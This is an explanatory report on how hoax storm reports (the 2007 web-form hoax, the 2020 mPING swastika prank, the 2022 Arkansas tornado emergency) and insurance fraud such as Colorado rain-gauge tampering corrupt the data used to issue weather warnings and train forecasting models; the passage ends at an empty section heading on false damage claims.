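# False Crowd-Sourced Reports and Insurance Fraud as Threats to the Data Behind Hazard Warnings

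## What are crowd-sourced hazard reports, and how do models learn from them?

A crowd-sourced hazard report is an observation of weather or damage that a member of the public or a volunteer sends in, usually through an app, a web form or a phone call. Weather services want these reports because radar beams pass above the ground. Radar can show a forecaster that a storm probably contains large hail, but not whether the hail is landing on a particular street, which a person there can see. Forecasters read the reports during the storm, and researchers use them months or years later to train machine-learning models and score forecasts.

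Some reports are wrong because people misjudge the wind, guess at the size of a hailstone or misremember the time. A few people make reports up, for fun or for money. The harm an invented report can do depends on where it ends up.

### Who sends reports, and how

In the United States, many reports come from storm spotters, volunteers who watch for severe weather and report it to the National Weather Service, the federal forecasting agency, through its SKYWARN programme. The agency's instruction to local offices on SKYWARN sets no national training standard, so "trained spotters" in different states may have learned different things.

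Anyone with a phone can report the weather through mPING, an app that the National Severe Storms Laboratory, a federal research centre in Oklahoma, built with the University of Oklahoma and released in December 2012. The user picks a type of weather from a list and taps "submit", and the phone adds the time and location. *Meteorological Phenomena Identification Near the Ground (mPING)* (Elmore, 2015) lists the choices: ten entries for precipitation (including "none"), hail from 0 to 10 inches in quarter-inch steps, five levels of wind damage, four levels of flooding, and a few other hazards such as landslides and fog. By early 2015 users had sent 720,000 reports, 9,744 of them in the busiest 24 hours.

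The reports are anonymous by design. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *mPING Frequently Asked Questions* page says even the project's staff cannot tell who sent each report, and describes the reports as "less trusted than trained spotter reports". The project dropped its web form when only 3% of observations came through it. Local forecast offices still hear from the public by phone, online and through social media.

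Other countries have similar systems. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, collects hail sizes through its own app, and the European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre asks people who have just felt an earthquake to describe the shaking in the LastQuake app. mPING accepts reports from anywhere in the world, though most come from the contiguous United States.

### One hail report, from phone to label

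Suppose a Kansas resident sees hail the size of golf balls. According to the National Severe Storms Laboratory's *Are raindrops falling on your head?*, a report she submits through the mPING app goes straight into a database at the University of Oklahoma and onto a public map. Many forecast offices keep that map on a large monitor. If she phones the local forecast office instead, she reaches a forecaster directly.

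The forecaster can then write a local storm report, the agency's quick, preliminary record of a single observation. The National Weather Service's *Multi-Purpose Weather Products Specification* (2022) tells offices to write one for hail of 0.75 inches or more, as close to real time as they can. The record gives the type of event, the time, the place, the size, the source and up to 500 characters of remarks. A letter before the size shows whether it was measured (M), estimated (E) or obtained by an unknown method (U). For example, hail estimated to be the size of a golf ball, or 1.75 inches, is recorded as "E1.75". The Storm Prediction Center, the agency's national severe-weather office, decodes these records into hourly and daily national lists, and a public data feed of them updates every five minutes.

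Local storm reports are the main raw material for Storm Data, the permanent record compiled later. A staff member at the local office prepares each month's entries afresh. The National Weather Service's *Storm Data Preparation* (2021) says that this person should compare storm reports with radar to establish the time, and that one of two senior meteorologists must certify the entries within 60 days of the end of the month. The office can correct an entry on its own authority for 18 months. The agency warns that it may not have verified information from outside sources, because of limited time and staff, and that it does not guarantee the record's accuracy. Permitted sources include "Public", "Social Media" and "Insurance Company", but the final publication omits the source. A report that arrives more than seven days after the storm goes only into Storm Data, with no preliminary report.

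In machine learning, a label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "large hail fell here". The model receives many examples, each pairing a description of the weather with a label, and adjusts until it can predict the label from the description. In *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance*, Flora, Varga and colleagues (2026) made labels from the reports in Storm Data. For each forecast, they collected every report of a tornado, hail over 1 inch or a gust over 50 knots within the forecast's window, extended by 15 minutes at either end in case the reported times were off. They drew a circle of 36 kilometres around each report, then labelled every grid point inside a circle "yes" and every other point "no".

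A single report therefore produces many labels. A circle of that radius covers about 4,070 square kilometres, or about 50 points on a grid with 9-kilometre spacing. A new forecast starts every hour and its window, with the margins, lasts four and a half hours, so the same report usually falls inside four or five forecasts. If nobody else nearby reported anything, the Kansas resident's report of golf-ball-sized hail would supply roughly 200 to 250 "yes" labels. That is still very few in a training set of about 8 million grid points. The researchers had a reason for using such a large circle, because when they tried radii of 9 and 18 kilometres, the models showed little or no skill.

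### Three uses of the same report

The first use of crowd-sourced reports is in live warnings. Within minutes of a report, a forecaster may issue a warning, extend an existing one or add the observation to its text. Reports of minor weather can also influence forecasters. On 12 November 2014, the forecast office in Fort Worth, Texas, updated its evening discussion partly because of a few mPING reports of light sleet, which a weather balloon then seemed to confirm.

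Training is slower. Nobody acts on a label when it enters the database, and a model may not meet it for years.

Forecast verification, which scores forecasts and warnings against what people observed, draws on the same records. The agency uses Storm Data to officially verify its own warnings, although hail under 1 inch does not count. METplus' *mPING* page, part of the documentation for a widely used verification package, recommends mPING reports for evaluating forecasts of precipitation type, hail size, wind and flooding. According to a federal case study titled *mPING*, comparison with the app's reports showed that the Rapid Refresh, a US forecast model, was predicting too few ice pellets. Its developers then found a typing error in the code.

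False reports are known to have affected live warnings, but the claim that they damage trained models is so far supported only by reasoning about how this could happen and by experiments in other fields.

### Models that learn from reports

The experimental Warn-on-Forecast system runs a set of computer forecasts that simulate individual thunderstorms a few hours ahead. It does not directly predict hail or tornadoes, so researchers train a second model to translate its output into probabilities of severe weather. Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards*, did this for forecasts up to two and a half hours ahead, using 81 days of spring storms. They labeled each predicted storm track, the area a storm might cross in half an hour, "yes" for hail if it contained a severe hail report. They labeled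 tracks for wind and tornadoes in the same way.

They acknowledged that the local storm reports used as labels are "error-prone", but wrote that no better record exists for individual hazards, that earlier studies had relied on them, and that the weather service uses them for its own official evaluations. All three reasons are fair, and the lack of a better record is hard to overcome. But a model trained on these labels learns to identify storms that were reported as severe, and some severe storms go unreported. Positive examples were also scarce. Only 1.2% of the storm tracks matched a tornado report, 2.5% a severe hail report and 4% a severe wind report.

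The 2026 work extended the approach to forecasts two to six hours ahead, using two kinds of model. One was gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. The other was a U-Net, a neural network designed for images. Both beat a carefully tuned baseline based on the rotation of simulated storms. The researchers trained the models on 75 days and tested them on another 33, and they labeled both sets in the same way, so a consistent bias in the reports would appear in both. They listed the storm reports among the study's limitations and left for future work the question of whether the biases show up in the predictions. The tree model's guidance runs "quasi-operationally" on a public site that forecasters can consult.

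mPING reports have served as labels too. In 2015 Elmore presented a random forest, a model that averages the votes of many decision trees, trained to tell rain, snow, freezing rain and ice pellets apart from the app's reports and an analysis of the atmosphere. For ice pellets it roughly tripled the skill score of the operational models. He called the data essential to the work, since the automatic stations at airports did not report ice pellets and nothing else covered the country.

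Google took its labels from news stories. Flash floods often happen far from any river gauge, so there was no global record from which a model could learn. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes how Google used its language model, Gemini, to build one from articles in 80 languages, translated into English. Gemini separated real floods from warnings and policy debates, turned phrases like "last Tuesday" into dates, and identified neighbourhoods and streets, which the software then matched to a map. The resulting dataset has 2.6 million flood records from more than 150 countries, going back to 2000.

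When the team checked records by hand, 60% were right about both place and time, and 82% were close enough to be useful, for instance in the correct district or within a day of the flood's peak. The other 18% were too far off to use, though nothing suggests that anyone was trying to deceive. In *Groundsource*, a conference abstract on what looks like an earlier version of the dataset with about 800,000 events, Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026) estimated 75% precision and acknowledged that news coverage favours recent events and populated places.

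Google then trained a flash-flood model on these records. It forecasts floods 24 hours ahead in squares of 20 by 20 kilometres, and its forecasts are now public. Zlydenko and Cohen (2026), in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, report that they limited the model to places with more than 100 people per square kilometre, because news reports are denser there. They also scored its alerts against the news-based records, so a correct alert counted as a false alarm if no newspaper had covered the flood. A manual audit of 100 alerts per continent found many such cases. News stories are not strictly crowd-sourced, since they pass through a journalist, but this model is still trained and scored on a record of what people noticed and passed on.

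### How wrong honest reports are

Crowd-sourced hazard reports are biased even when nobody fabricates them, and any estimate of the damage from fabricated reports needs to account for that existing bias. *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, 2021) reproduces maps on which US hail and tornado reports trace out cities and roads, because that is where the observers are. Elmore made the same point about mPING observations, writing on a slide that they come from "Where the people are!" A model trained on such data may predict too much hail in towns and too little in the countryside, and may repeat that pattern in regions where nobody has checked it.

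In comparisons with instruments, published by Edwards and co-workers in 2018 and shown by McGovern and colleagues, people overestimated wind speed and favoured round numbers such as 60, 65 and 70 knots. Overestimates matter most near a threshold. If gusts above 50 knots are labelled severe, an observer who adds ten knots to a 45-knot gust causes it to be wrongly labelled as severe.

Reported hail sizes are imprecise because people compare the stones with household objects, which vary in size. The National Weather Service gives its staff a conversion table but warns them that a softball can be anywhere from 3.50 to 5.09 inches across. It advises against using "marble-size" and "dime-size" at all. Locations can also be inaccurate, because a phone with poor satellite reception reports the position of the nearest cell tower, which may be a few miles away. mPING does not let users correct the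 location, partly because a movable pin would give them another way to misreport.

Instruments that could replace human reports have biases too. Radar estimates of hail tend to be too high, and owners of the popular PurpleAir air-quality sensors live in whiter and richer neighbourhoods than the US average.

### Label noise, data poisoning and two adversaries

Label noise means wrong labels from any cause, including all the errors above. If nobody sees a hailstorm on an empty plain, the label is "no" when it should be "yes", and an overestimated gust produces a "yes" that should be "no". Data poisoning is narrower and means deliberately corrupting training data so that the model trained on it is wrong.

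A single false hail report has the same effect on a model's training whether its sender was careless or lying, but honest errors and invented reports form different patterns. Honest errors follow habits that researchers can measure and partly correct, such as the tendency of reports to cluster around cities and round numbers. A person who invents reports can choose their place, time and quantity, nearly always adds events rather than hiding them, and can watch how the checks work and adapt.

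Environmental scientists had written a good deal about honest errors before 2021. McGovern and colleagues added a category for dishonest ones. Their position paper, written for a broad scientific readership, lists ways artificial intelligence can go wrong in environmental science, and one entry under training data reads "Data is affected by adversaries". They count the weather as an adversary because a violent storm can destroy the sensors meant to record it or cut their power. They also describe two human adversaries, the hoaxer and the insurance fraudster. Their example of a hoaxer is someone who filed false wind reports in mPING along the border of Alabama, drawing the state's outline on the map. The fraudster wants a payout for damage the weather did not cause, and they cite an estimate that around 10% of weather-related claims are fraudulent.

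The Alabama hoaxer seems to have wanted a picture on a map, and a fraudulent claimant wants a new roof, so neither quite fits the definition of a poisoner. Corrupting a model would be a side effect, probably one they never thought about. This is mildly reassuring, because someone who isn't targeting a model won't pick the reports that would damage it most. But their reports are still deliberate and can come in clusters, which makes them worse than the same number of scattered mistakes.

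False crowd-sourced reports and fraudulent insurance claims also reach training data in different ways. A false mPING report enters the app's own database at once, and any model trained on that database can learn from it. It reaches Storm Data only if someone at a forecast office believes it and records it. A fraudulent insurance claim starts outside the weather record and becomes a label only if it leads to a storm report, for example because the claimant also reports the hail or because the local office accepts the insurer as a source. McGovern and colleagues state that fraudulent reports can appear in the severe-weather databases, but they do not trace a case from claim to database, and they did not train a model with and without the Alabama reports to measure the difference. Their statement that such data "would be detrimental to any AI model" is a plausible inference from how training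 works, but it is probably too broad, since a few hundred false wind reports might ruin a small model of Alabama and barely change a national one.

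## Who has filed false storm reports, and what did they cause?

The false reports that drew Alabama on the mPING map were conspicuous, but no published account links them to a false warning. Other hoaxers have done more harm with fewer reports. In 2007, someone submitted false reports through a public web form that contributed to at least four unnecessary thunderstorm warnings, and in 2022, false reporting by a woman in Ohio contributed to a tornado emergency in Arkansas.

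Known hoaxes are rare. In the late 2000s, a National Weather Service spokesman estimated that there was perhaps one in an average year, according to an Associated Press story in the Sun Journal. His estimate can only include hoaxes that somebody noticed.

### The web-form reports of 2007

In 2007 the websites of local forecast offices had a form on which anyone could report the weather anonymously. The form normally brought in 40 to 50 reports a month. Trained spotters used separate sites that required a password. Starting in mid- or late April, somebody used the public form to report false severe weather in Wisconsin and Illinois, including around Milwaukee, La Crosse, Chicago and Lincoln. Geboy (2007), in *Tampering with the Weather Service Hurts Everybody*, counted more than 50 false sightings in six weeks. More than 25 came from one computer over one weekend in June, according to Guckeen's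 *FBI, weather service investigating false reports*.

Some of the false reports described modest events, such as fallen trees or nickel-sized hail, which was just above the three-quarter-inch threshold for severe hail at the time. The sender also waited for real storms. Tom Schwein, an administrator at the agency's regional office in Kansas City, said that the reported times and places matched radar and satellite data, and that the reported damage fit the structure of the storm.

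The timing worked because of how forecasters decide to issue warnings. Rusty Kapela, of the forecast office near Milwaukee, told reporters that forecasters consider radar, the state of the atmosphere and spotter reports, and in most cases need "two out of three" before they issue a warning, according to Claims Journal. On a stormy day the atmosphere already favours severe weather, so if the radar is ambiguous, one believable report can supply the second factor.

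The sender's reports were the final evidence for about four severe thunderstorm warnings that a later review judged unwarranted, according to News On 6's *FBI Investigating Bogus Reports To Weather Service* (2007), an Associated Press story. Schwein said people had taken cover for nothing. When The Pitch's *Katie Talks* followed up the case, an FBI spokesman would confirm only "some emergency response mobilization" in Wisconsin.

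The most dramatic report came on 25 April, when the sender claimed that a tornado had caused damage and injuries in Blue Mound, a small town in central Illinois. WAND-TV, in nearby Decatur, replaced its normal programmes with about three hours of storm coverage. The false report does not account for all of that coverage, because severe weather was crossing the county, and both the local forecast office and the county's emergency coordinator said that the tornado warning was based on reports from spotters. The clearest harm was to the spotters' work, since they spent time trying to confirm damage that did not exist instead of watching the clouds for rotation.

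Forecasters became suspicious when reports from widely separated counties shared one internet address. Offices across the Upper Midwest then flagged anything from that address, and forecasters started checking the address behind every report. The agency added a red notice to the form, warning that false statements were a federal crime. The FBI worked on subpoenas for records that would show who had registered the address, but it had made no arrests when The Pitch asked. The agency kept the form open because trained spotters are not everywhere and the public had sent in some important information.

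The problem recurred on a smaller scale in June 2021, when Buckles, a forecaster at the Morristown office in Tennessee, asked on an internal software forum whether he could block an internet address that kept sending bogus reports (Buckles, 2021, *Spam Public Storm Report Issue*). He valued the software because it let his office quickly turn public submissions into local storm reports. It had no way to block an address, although forecasters had learned to look at internet addresses 14 years earlier. The developer promised a way to block abusive users in the next version.

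### Hoaxes by email and telephone

The Sun Journal story describes two hoaxes within a week in June, also in the late 2000s, with different outcomes.

The first case was in Bella Vista, a retirement community in north-western Arkansas, during a storm with real wind and hail. Someone told KYTV, a Missouri television station, that a funnel cloud was moving along a highway and had just destroyed a McDonald's. The attached photograph was actually an Associated Press picture of an older tornado in Oklahoma. A KYTV forecaster reported the claim on air and passed it to the weather service's Tulsa office, where staff spent 20 minutes checking it while violent storms continued elsewhere. The head of that office said they might have misjudged another storm if they had lost track of the overall situation. Employees of the McDonald's exposed the hoax when they told reporters that the restaurant was fine.

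Three days later, a caller used the Charleston, South Carolina, office's telephone line for storm spotters to report damage in Liberty County, Georgia, where forecasters had already issued a tornado warning based on radar. The call made the warning seem more urgent, and the office sent storm reports to the media. A contributor to *Hoax Reports*, a discussion among storm chasers on Stormtrack, wrote that the caller had claimed more than two dozen damaged houses and three injured people, and that emergency crews found nothing. These details are second-hand but plausible, since the contributor said he knew the reporter on the story.

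The false reports in the Charleston case may have affected the data as well as the warning. If the reports sent to the media were local storm reports, as seems likely, the invented damage entered the weather service's preliminary record. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone later removed it.

John Robinson, the severe-weather coordinator at the Little Rock office, took a lesson from Bella Vista and told his meteorologists that a report of a single tree across a road was probably fine, but that a hoaxer's report was "going to be spectacular". This rule is a sensible way to save forecasters' time, but it would have missed many of the reports from 2007, because that sender often invented fallen trees.

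In 2012 a 13-year-old boy near Nashville used his father's mobile phone to report false tornadoes to the National Weather Service office in Norman, Oklahoma, days before a deadly tornado struck Woodward, Oklahoma. Surette (2012), in *National Weather Service Faces Pitfalls Of Instant Online Information*, wrote that similar calls had also been a problem in Lubbock, Texas, and in Tennessee. The meteorologists suspected a fake and traced the calls to the boy. Rick Smith, of the Norman office, described false reports as a federal offence, but the boy got only a verbal warning. The agency said it had recognised the fakes quickly because it relies on more than one source. Surette does not mention any weather warning issued because of the calls.

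A telephone number helps only if it belongs to the caller. According to the Stormtrack discussion, another hoaxer gave a forecast office an unlisted number and gave KYTV the number of a couple in their eighties.

### The mPING flood of July 2020

By 2020 anyone with the mPING app could put a report straight onto a public map, so a hoaxer no longer needed to persuade a forecaster or a television station.

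In July 2020 users covered that map with false reports. Sweeney's *Swastika, other hateful hacks force NOAA to shut down its weather-reporting app*, citing the Washington Post, says the senders falsified their locations, drew a swastika across part of the United States, and filed storm reports from Hiroshima, Nagasaki, Auschwitz and Tiananmen Square. Tim Halbach, a National Weather Service meteorologist, pointed out an outline of Alabama on Twitter, and other users noticed reports of baseball-sized hail in Pennsylvania and a mudslide in New York City. *Weather App Suspended After User Reports False Incidents to Recreate Swastika* describes false flood reports scattered across New Mexico and the Big Bend area of Texas. It also cites Keli Pirtle, the National Severe Storms Laboratory's spokeswoman, as saying that the senders had overridden their devices' locations.

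Probably few people believed the false reports, but the app could do little to reject them. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's undated FAQ page says that its quality control only checks that each message has the proper format. Newer versions of the app limit each user to one report every 30 seconds, which still allows 120 an hour. Otherwise, the project relies on users' reports agreeing with one another, on the theory that only a county-wide or nationwide conspiracy could corrupt the data.

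That theory assumes that each report comes from a different person, who is at the location their phone reports. But one person who can falsify locations can send as many reports as a whole county would. In places where hardly anyone uses the app, such as the deserts of western Texas, there are also too few honest reports to outnumber the false ones. Because the app protects users by keeping them anonymous, the project could not look up who had sent the reports or how many people were involved. No published account identifies any of the senders.

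The federal agency responsible for the project shut the app down and said it would rework it. Sweeney's story in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram (2020), published on 14 July, gave no date for the app's return. Judging by its app store listings, the app was probably back within about seven weeks of the shutdown. The Android description, preserved in AppGoblin's *mPING Summary*, announces an update on 2 September 2020 and urges users to download it. AppGoblin also lists an iPhone version dated 17 September. Neither listing describes what the developers changed.

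Elizabeth Leitman, another National Weather Service meteorologist, complained that the false reports were making her job harder and were appearing in several states. The shutdown also prevented honest users from sending observations through the app for several weeks of the summer storm season, and nobody can collect those observations now.

### Arkansas, 11 April 2022

The false reports from Ohio reached forecasters through a more trusted channel. Spotter Network, a volunteer-run non-profit, passes its members' reports to the National Weather Service, broadcasters and emergency managers. Spotter Network (2022) said in its newsletter that it had more than 82,000 members and that they had sent 3,157 reports in 2021, including 302 of tornadoes. Members must take online training before they can report. The weather service encourages its offices to use the network's reports where appropriate.

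On the night of 11 April, as severe storms crossed Arkansas, a woman in Cleveland, Ohio, sent five false reports for the state through the network and three more to the Tulsa office. In one of the reports, she claimed that a large tornado was heading for Jacksonville and Cabot, two towns north-east of Little Rock. The fullest account comes from Dennis Cavanaugh, then the warning coordination meteorologist at the Little Rock office, in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

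Cavanaugh gave several reasons why his colleagues believed her. She knew enough about weather to make her reports plausible. Forecasters could not see the name of the person reporting, and the software let members enter their own coordinates, so nothing on the screen showed that she was in Ohio. Her reports were marked "unverified", but so was every other report from the network for 16 years, and he estimated that 99% of those were made in good faith. Forecasters therefore had little reason to treat the label as a warning.

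Iowa Environmental Mesonet's *VTEC Product Browser*, an archive of National Weather Service warnings, shows that the Little Rock office issued a tornado warning at 7:58 p.m. because radar showed rotation. At 8:13 p.m. the office upgraded the warning to a tornado emergency, the most urgent form, and told people around Little Rock Air Force Base that a "large and destructive tornado" was on the ground. It repeated the emergency at 8:21 and 8:32. The bulletins cite radar as the source and don't mention spotters, so someone reading the archive later would have no reason to suspect that a false report played any part.

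A weak tornado did occur. The National Weather Service's *NWS Damage Survey for 04/11/2022 Tornado Event* (2022) puts it on the ground near Cato from 8:07 to 8:18 p.m., with peak winds of about 90 miles per hour. It mostly uprooted trees and injured nobody. The ordinary tornado warning was therefore justified, but the emergency was not. By the survey's timing, the tornado had already ended when the office issued its last two bulletins, which described a large tornado.

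Cavanaugh said he could not tell how far the woman's report had influenced the decision to declare an emergency. An emergency manager had also told the office that the storm had badly damaged homes. The damage was real, but large hail driven by winds of 60 to 70 miles per hour had caused it. The National Weather Service later explained that forecasters had assumed a tornado was destroying property, and that some tornado sightings also appeared to be wrong. The same office declared another emergency four days later after a similar confusion over hail, so the damage reports might well have been enough on their own to prompt the first. The false report was a contributing cause, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main one.

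Nobody was hurt, but television stations covered the storm as an emergency. Cavanaugh worried more about the longer-term effect. He said his office now found it harder to trust anything from Spotter Network, and he thought this unfair to an organisation with a very clean history. Forecasters have seconds to decide on a warning, so they lose valuable time when they doubt honest spotters.

Accounts differ on whether the woman "hacked" the network. According to the Democrat-Gazette, Cavanaugh said she had apparently hacked into it, and he told THV11, a Little Rock television station, that she was "basically hacking that system". But John Wetter, the network's president, said in FOX Weather's *Meteorologists battle storm of disinformation during severe weather outbreaks* that the user had been a member for a few months and had little history of reporting. Wetter's account is more convincing because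 he had access to the membership records, and Cavanaugh himself described a member using a standard feature to enter false coordinates. Neither man described a breach of the network's security.

Spotter Network noticed a problem within a couple of hours of the storms and traced the sender's internet address, but the Little Rock office did not learn until days later that she was in Cleveland. When the network contacted her, she said someone had hacked her phone. The network asked for proof, received none and banned her account.

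In the same 2022 newsletter, the network announced that members could no longer enter coordinates by hand, "due to abuse of this option". It did not mention the Arkansas case, but the timing is consistent with a link, since Cavanaugh was still describing the feature as available after the hoax. The network also reminded members that they must display their real names and keep a current phone number on file, or lose their accounts.

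Before the change, the network let spotters enter coordinates manually so that they could mark, for instance, the exact point where a tornado crossed a road without standing there. Now a spotter who watches a tornado from a few miles away must describe its direction in words, and anyone who later uses only the coordinates will put the tornado where the spotter stood.

Spotter Network already had an unusually thorough review system, but it could not have stopped the message about Jacksonville and Cabot, because the network sends each report to forecasters instantly and volunteers review it afterwards. In 2021 the volunteers completed 98,540 reviews, about 31 for every report, and neither reviewer nor reporter knew who the other was. These reviews can improve an honest spotter's next report and perhaps expose a persistent liar.

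### Conspicuous pranks and plausible lies

The mass of false reports sent to mPING was the most offensive case and probably the least dangerous. Nobody would issue a flood warning based on reports that form a swastika, because the shape proves they were fabricated. Researchers who know about the episode can also exclude the affected days.

Even so, the shape is visible only on a map. Each report is a single database row with a time, a place and a type of weather, and hail in Pennsylvania in July is plausible. A researcher who had never heard of the prank and fed the rows to a model without plotting them could easily miss it.

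A false report sent during a real storm is much harder to detect, because the sender can check the radar first and write a report that fits it. The false reports in 2007 matched the radar, presumably for this reason, and comparing such reports with radar would tend to confirm them. According to the AP story in the Sun Journal, the public access to live weather data that helps people judge their own danger also helps hoaxers sound credible.

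The best-documented plausible hoaxes came to light mainly because of where the messages were sent from. In 2007, reports supposedly from many counties came from one internet address, and in 2022 the address was in the wrong state. Bella Vista was an exception, because the sender named a restaurant that people could call. Someone who sent a single modest report from a phone a few miles from the storm would leave none of these clues. There may be very few such people, but the known cases can't show how common they are, because almost all involve hoaxers who sent many reports, were far from the storm or made extravagant claims.

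Cavanaugh's remedy was to recruit more honest spotters, so that a false report would stand out against theirs. This should work in a city in the afternoon, but it offers less protection at night in the countryside, where the weather service admits that reports may be sparse or missing and a forecaster is most tempted to rely on the only report available.

### Why they did it

The motives are mostly guesswork. Nobody publicly identified the sender in 2007, and Geboy could suggest only "nerd weather bragging rights" as a motive. Schwein thought that the person knew a good deal about severe weather reports, and Cavanaugh said much the same about the woman in Ohio. Their apparent expertise makes them more worrying than hoaxers without it, because the knowledge that helps spotters make good reports also helps hoaxers make convincing false ones.

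The people who flooded mPING with false reports evidently wanted attention. The swastikas and the reference to Auschwitz suggest that they also wanted to offend, and the outline of Alabama may have been a political joke. On 9 July 2020, days before the outline appeared in the news, a government watchdog criticised senior weather officials for rebuking their Birmingham, Alabama, office after it contradicted President Trump about Hurricane Dorian (Associated Press, *Watchdog details storm of political pressure in Sharpiegate*, 2020). No source connects the prank with that affair.

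None of these hoaxers is known to have made any money from a false report.

### Penalties on paper

The notice that the weather service put on its web form in 2007 listed penalties of up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Those penalties apply to knowingly making a false statement to the federal government on any subject.

The U.S. Code section *False weather reports* makes it a crime to issue a counterfeit forecast or warning and pass it off as the government's, with a maximum of 90 days in prison. It would apply to someone who publishes a fake tornado warning under the weather service's name, but not to someone who tells the weather service about hail that never fell. News coverage sometimes confuses the two kinds of falsehood, as FOX Weather did when it mentioned federal laws against "false weather reports" in connection with the Arkansas case.

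Prosecutors have to show that the sender meant to deceive. Debbie Groom, the interim federal prosecutor for western Arkansas at the time of the Bella Vista hoax, said that the law would not apply to an innocent mistake. This requirement protects the volunteers the system depends on, who sometimes mistake a low cloud for a tornado. It also allows a hoaxer to claim to have made a mistake, a defence that is stronger when the report is plausible.

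When the Associated Press asked about the Bella Vista and Charleston hoaxes, the weather service's spokesman could find no record that anyone had ever prosecuted a hoaxer. The later cases were similar. In 2022 Cavanaugh said that, to his knowledge, nobody had contacted the FBI about the woman in Ohio, and that doing so would probably waste the FBI's time. Investigators would have needed data from her phone, which would be hard to get without her cooperation, and telephone companies can be reluctant to help. Investigators would have even less information about who sent a false report through mPING, because its reports are anonymous.

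Since at least 2013, the National Weather Service has told local offices to pass serious cases of false reporting to regional and national headquarters, where an official must archive them (*The SKYWARN Weather Spotter Program*, 2013). The 2022 edition keeps the rule and mentions possible legal support from government lawyers. The agency should therefore have a better list of hoaxes than anyone could assemble from newspapers. That list would still be incomplete, because the rule covers only false spotter reports that significantly affect live warnings. It would omit a false report that misled no forecaster but stayed in a database.

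## How do insurance fraud and betting distort weather records?

Most hoaxers who mislead forecasters seem to want attention, but other people falsify weather data for money. Some tamper with the instrument whose reading triggers a payment, as two Colorado ranchers did to collect drought insurance. Others file insurance claims for damage that the weather did not cause. A false claim affects the weather record only if someone later treats it as evidence of a storm, for instance by using insurance claims as labels for a hail model.

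Guilty pleas prove that the tampering happened, but the evidence that false claims have corrupted a storm record is much weaker. Betting on the weather has recently added another motive. Some bets pay out on the number of tornado reports, so bettors have a reason to invent reports as well as to tamper with instruments.

### Drought insurance and blocked rain gauges

Most crop insurance pays farmers who can show a loss, but rainfall-index insurance pays when official gauges record too little rain in the farmer's area, whether or not the crop suffered. The US Department of Agriculture runs such a programme for pasture and forage crops, and The Colorado Sun explained how it works in an investigation of the fraud.

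The programme divides the land into squares 17 miles across. A farmer chooses two important months, such as April and May for hay, and a rainfall threshold, such as 80% of the long-term average. The policy pays if the rainfall recorded for the square is at or below the threshold. Cover worth $2,000 costs about $200. The government pays roughly half of that, and the farmer owes the rest only at the end of the season. These generous terms, and the lack of any need to prove a loss, probably help explain why enrolled land grew from 98 million acres in 2018 to 291 million in 2023.

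The index is vulnerable because every payment in a square depends on a few gauges. The Colorado Sun puts the minimum at four reliable stations per square. Suppose the index were a plain average of four gauges in a normal season. If one gauge recorded no rain for the two months, the average would drop to 75% of normal, and every policy with an 80% threshold would pay, even though the farmers had normal crops. The real index may weight its gauges differently, but it still depends on very few of them.

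Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers raised cattle and grew fodder near Springfield, in dry south-eastern Colorado. According to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, 2024), they and others tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017, covering some before storms and blocking or disconnecting others. National Weather Service staff operated some of the gauges, which belonged to the service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The Colorado Sun reported that the conspirators had collected about $3 million in insurance payouts by the end of June 2017.

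Esch and Jagers pleaded guilty. A criminal court sentenced Esch to two months in prison and Jagers to six, and ordered them to pay a combined $3.1 million in restitution. Separately, they agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle civil allegations, without admitting liability beyond their guilty pleas. The Colorado Sun added the two figures and at one point called the $6.6 million total "bogus insurance payouts", which is about twice what the fraud brought in.

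### Why the weather office suspected its equipment

Forecasters had noticed that gauges recorded no rain in towns where, over the winter and spring, storm clouds had looked likely to bring it. Repair crews also kept finding damage, starting with cut wires at Syracuse, Kansas, on New Year's Day 2017. More than a dozen repair tickets followed in the spring.

Jennifer Stark, who ran the weather service's office in Pueblo, Colorado, at the time, told The Colorado Sun that she had wondered whether this type of gauge was failing. It had not occurred to her or her staff that people were tampering with the gauges. Her guess was reasonable, because gauges do break and she has seen no other case of tampering in 31 years at the agency. Fraud investigators at the Department of Agriculture, who had seen warning signs in the insurance data, contacted her office in early 2017. It took both the office's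 strange readings and the investigators' records of strange payouts to fully explain what had happened.

Deliberate tampering is also harder to detect than ordinary breakdowns. A gauge that fails at random will be out of order on both dry and wet days, and its neighbours will usually still be working. The conspirators chose which days to tamper, and one of Esch's farmhands covered the gauges in his sector just before rainstorms while others dealt with gauges elsewhere. If several neighbouring gauges all miss the same storm, comparing them may suggest that the storm brought no rain.

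Investigators also could not identify the culprits from the insurance data alone. Anyone with a policy in an affected square could have received a drought payment without knowing about the fraud, so investigators had to avoid implicating innocent growers.

### What happened to the false readings

It is unclear from the prosecutors' announcement and the Colorado Sun's investigation whether anyone removed the false readings from the climate record or from the gridded rainfall maps that researchers build from gauges. A false zero is worse than a missing value because software can skip a missing value or estimate it from nearby gauges, but it treats a zero as a dry day. A gridded map can then show too little rain across the surrounding area, and a model trained on the data would learn that some real storms produced little or no rain.

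Correcting the record would be difficult. A repair ticket gives the date a technician found the damage, but the gauge may have been giving false readings for days or weeks before that. Some tampering may have left no ticket. Jagers's son put a cake pan over the Springfield gauge in March 2017, and someone found it before he came back to collect it after the storm. If he had returned sooner, the only trace would have been a reading of no rain on a day when it rained.

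The scheme may also have begun before the period covered by the guilty pleas. The farmhand who became a whistleblower told investigators that it had been running since at least 2010. His word alone is weak evidence, because he had spent much of the previous two years extorting money from Esch. Prosecutors looked into years before and after the period in the pleas but ran into the time limits for bringing charges. The pleas cover what prosecutors could establish in court, so a climatologist would be unwise to assume that every reading from outside that period is sound.

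The ranchers' rain-gauge fraud erased real events from the record, whereas a false hail report adds one that did not happen. Members of the public can rarely erase an event, because a report of "no hail here" does not usually cancel someone else's report of hail. Forecasters and researchers can therefore expect false public reports mostly to produce too many events, and gauge fraud to produce too few where money depends on the readings.

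### False damage claims

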